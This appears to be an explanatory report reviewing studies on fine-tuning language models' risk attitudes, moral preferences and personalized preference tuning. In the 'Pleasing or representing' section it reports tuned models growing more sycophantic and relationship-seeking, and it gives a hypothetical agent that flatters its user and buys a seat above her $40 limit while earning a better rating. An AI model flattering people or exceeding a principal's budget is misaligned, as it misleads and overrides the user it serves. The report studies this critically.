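Fine-tuning can replace a model's default attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster, who found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse by default, also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they chose in advance. They used the same utility formula, in which r measures risk aversion, to calculate how much better one portfolio in each pair should be under the target r. They then trained the model until the gap between its scores for the two answers was proportional to that difference. Additional terms in the objective discouraged the model from favoring an answer because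 of its position, or changing the odds between two answers when a worse third option appeared.

The table gives results on portfolios that were not in the training data. The last row gives the return that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% needs to match one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, as in the earlier comparison.

| | Original model | Nearly risk-neutral version | Risk-averse version |
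|---|---|---|---|
| Target r | None | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Measured r | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Return needed | 14% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

If each target represents a principal, the transmission slope between the two is 1.02. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of their estimates, but both fall outside the intervals implied by the reported standard errors. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, since neither miss changes the required return by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

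Consistency did not improve in every respect. The risk-averse version was more easily swayed by an irrelevant third option than the original model was, and its rankings were circular in five of 120 sets of three portfolios.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's weights can hold very different valuations, so the defaults of finished models are not inherent to the technology. But the researchers supplied the target as a number. The retired teacher who wants a portfolio doesn't know her r, so someone would have to estimate it from her choices, and training would reproduce any error in that estimate as precisely as it would a correct value. The tests also covered only portfolio questions answered with a single letter.

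*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a preference learned in one setting carries over to others. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees that move before responding. Mutual cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection, but a player who defects on a cooperator earns the most.

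The self-interested version learned to maximize its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to weigh that payoff equally with what it would earn if the other player acted as it did. Each version trained on 400 invented examples with different payoffs. Each example included worked reasoning and the best choice for that type of player, and the researchers mostly picked payoffs for which other types would choose differently.

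Before training, GPT-4o repaid cooperation 98% of the time when it moved second, while people did so 31% of the time. After training, the self-interested version repaid it 0% of the time and the moral version 89%. Describing the two characters in the prompt, without training, left cooperation high for both.

The researchers also estimated the preferences implied by play in this game, a trust game and a bargaining game. The weight on the moral term was 0.17 for the self-interested version, whose target was 0, and 0.41 for the moral version, whose target was 0.5. The difference between the two versions was therefore about half of what was intended. Both versions were meant to have no aversion to earning more than the other player, but the estimated aversion was 0.22 for the self-interested version and 0.44 for the moral one, down from 0.61 in the original model. Some of the original model's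 aversion may therefore have remained. However, Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as summaries of behavior and note that the moral weight is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act as it does.

The preferences carried over to other settings, but unevenly. In the trust game, where a first player invests money and a second decides whether to share the proceeds, the moral version shared 88% of the time and the self-interested version 55%. A purely self-interested player would never share, because keeping the money always pays more.

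The researchers also asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, about the likelihood of buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested version's answer was 20 if a family member would be riding along and 87.5 if a coworker would. The moral version's answers were 66 and 67. Self-interest does not seem to explain the lower answer for family, because the same version's answer was 0 for a car that always protects its passengers, again with a family member aboard. People's average answer to that question was 46.

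In a final test, two copies of the same version set prices as rival sellers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the self-interested copies charged an average of 1.73 and the moral copies 1.64. When the prompt encouraged them to explore lower prices, the averages were 1.48 and 1.44. Changing the prompt therefore shifted average prices by 0.20 to 0.25, while changing the trained preference shifted them by 0.04 to 0.09.

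### Learning from one person's ratings

Most people can't write down a utility function, but they can say which of two responses they prefer. Ordinary preference tuning discards the identity of the person judging. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that keeps that information.

The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using ratings of model responses that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave in 2023. They trained one version with standard DPO on everyone's ratings pooled together. The other version also learned a short numerical code for each person, equivalent to ten tokens, which the software places before that person's prompts. Training adjusts the code and the shared weights together to make the model more likely to write what that person preferred. People who have given no ratings get a generic code.

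Two years later, 530 of the raters returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which. These were the two tuned versions, the original Llama model, and a prompted one that received a written description of the participant. The raters also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10, though no one was charged.

| Model | Willingness to pay, relative to the original | Chosen for best first response |
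|---|---|---|
| Personalized tuning | +$0.43 | 31.8% |
| Pooled tuning | +$0.33 | 28.5% |
| Original | $0 | 22.0% |
| Prompted with a description | −$0.22 | 17.7% |

Pooled tuning delivered about three-quarters of the gain from personalized tuning, and the remaining 10-cent difference was only marginally significant. Pooling the judgments of people from 75 countries evidently did not make the model worse for the typical participant. One reason may be that people largely agree on what makes a good response. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model can adapt to people through the topics they raise, since people who ask similar questions may like similar answers.

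Response length also explains some of the results. The tuned models wrote longer responses, which participants tended to prefer, and the prompted model wrote the shortest. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the original, but much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. The poor result for prompting may not apply to leading commercial models, because the researchers tested it on small open models with unoptimized instructions.

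These payments measure how much people value a chatbot, not whether the chatbot values concert seats as its user does. We therefore can't infer from the small difference between personalized and pooled tuning how much either would homogenize agents' purchases.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. When they ranked the conversations a real participant had held, their rankings agreed with the participant's own on 61% of pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.22). When they held their own conversations first, agreement fell to about 56%. By comparison, participants' rankings agreed with their own ratings on about 79% of pairs.

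Simulated users who held their own conversations also ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed model 7%, although the order was random. Their conversations differed far less from one another than real people's did. This is a reason to be cautious about the proxy auction, where a simulated bidder may be easier to understand than a real one.

### Pleasing or representing

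The tuned models were also more flattering. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI judge scored the two tuned models 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences with the user. This comparison combines the personalized and pooled models, so it links flattery to preference tuning in general, not to personalization.

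Participants rewarded these traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The increase was larger for specific, tailored content, at 4.88 points, and this trait also increased with tuning. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the models suggests that specificity added about two points to the ratings and sycophancy about one. Flattery therefore accounted for less than half of what people liked, but training on ratings rewards both traits.

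An agent can earn a good rating while exceeding its principal's budget. If Ana sets a limit of $40, an agent that praises her taste and buys her a $60 seat may earn a better rating than one that tells her nothing is available under $40, even though only the second respected her limit. Training on ratings of the conversation would favor the first agent unless the raters also checked the purchase.

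Personal data take effort to collect. The 2023 participants gave an average of about 46 ratings each, far more than the two interactions the best auction proxy needed with its simulated bidders. Once trained, however, the personal code added only ten tokens to each prompt, compared with an average of 175 to 581 for the written descriptions. The data may also stay useful for some time. In 2025, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although nearly half chose to edit it.

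People care how an agent learns their preferences. Participants gave methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. The more acceptable methods also require more work from people. Both kinds produce a sensitive record, because a seller who learned that Chloe would pay $120 for a ticket could charge her $119.

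Researchers could test representation directly by asking the same participants to choose among priced options, having the personalized and pooled models choose on their behalf, and comparing the two models' transmission slopes.
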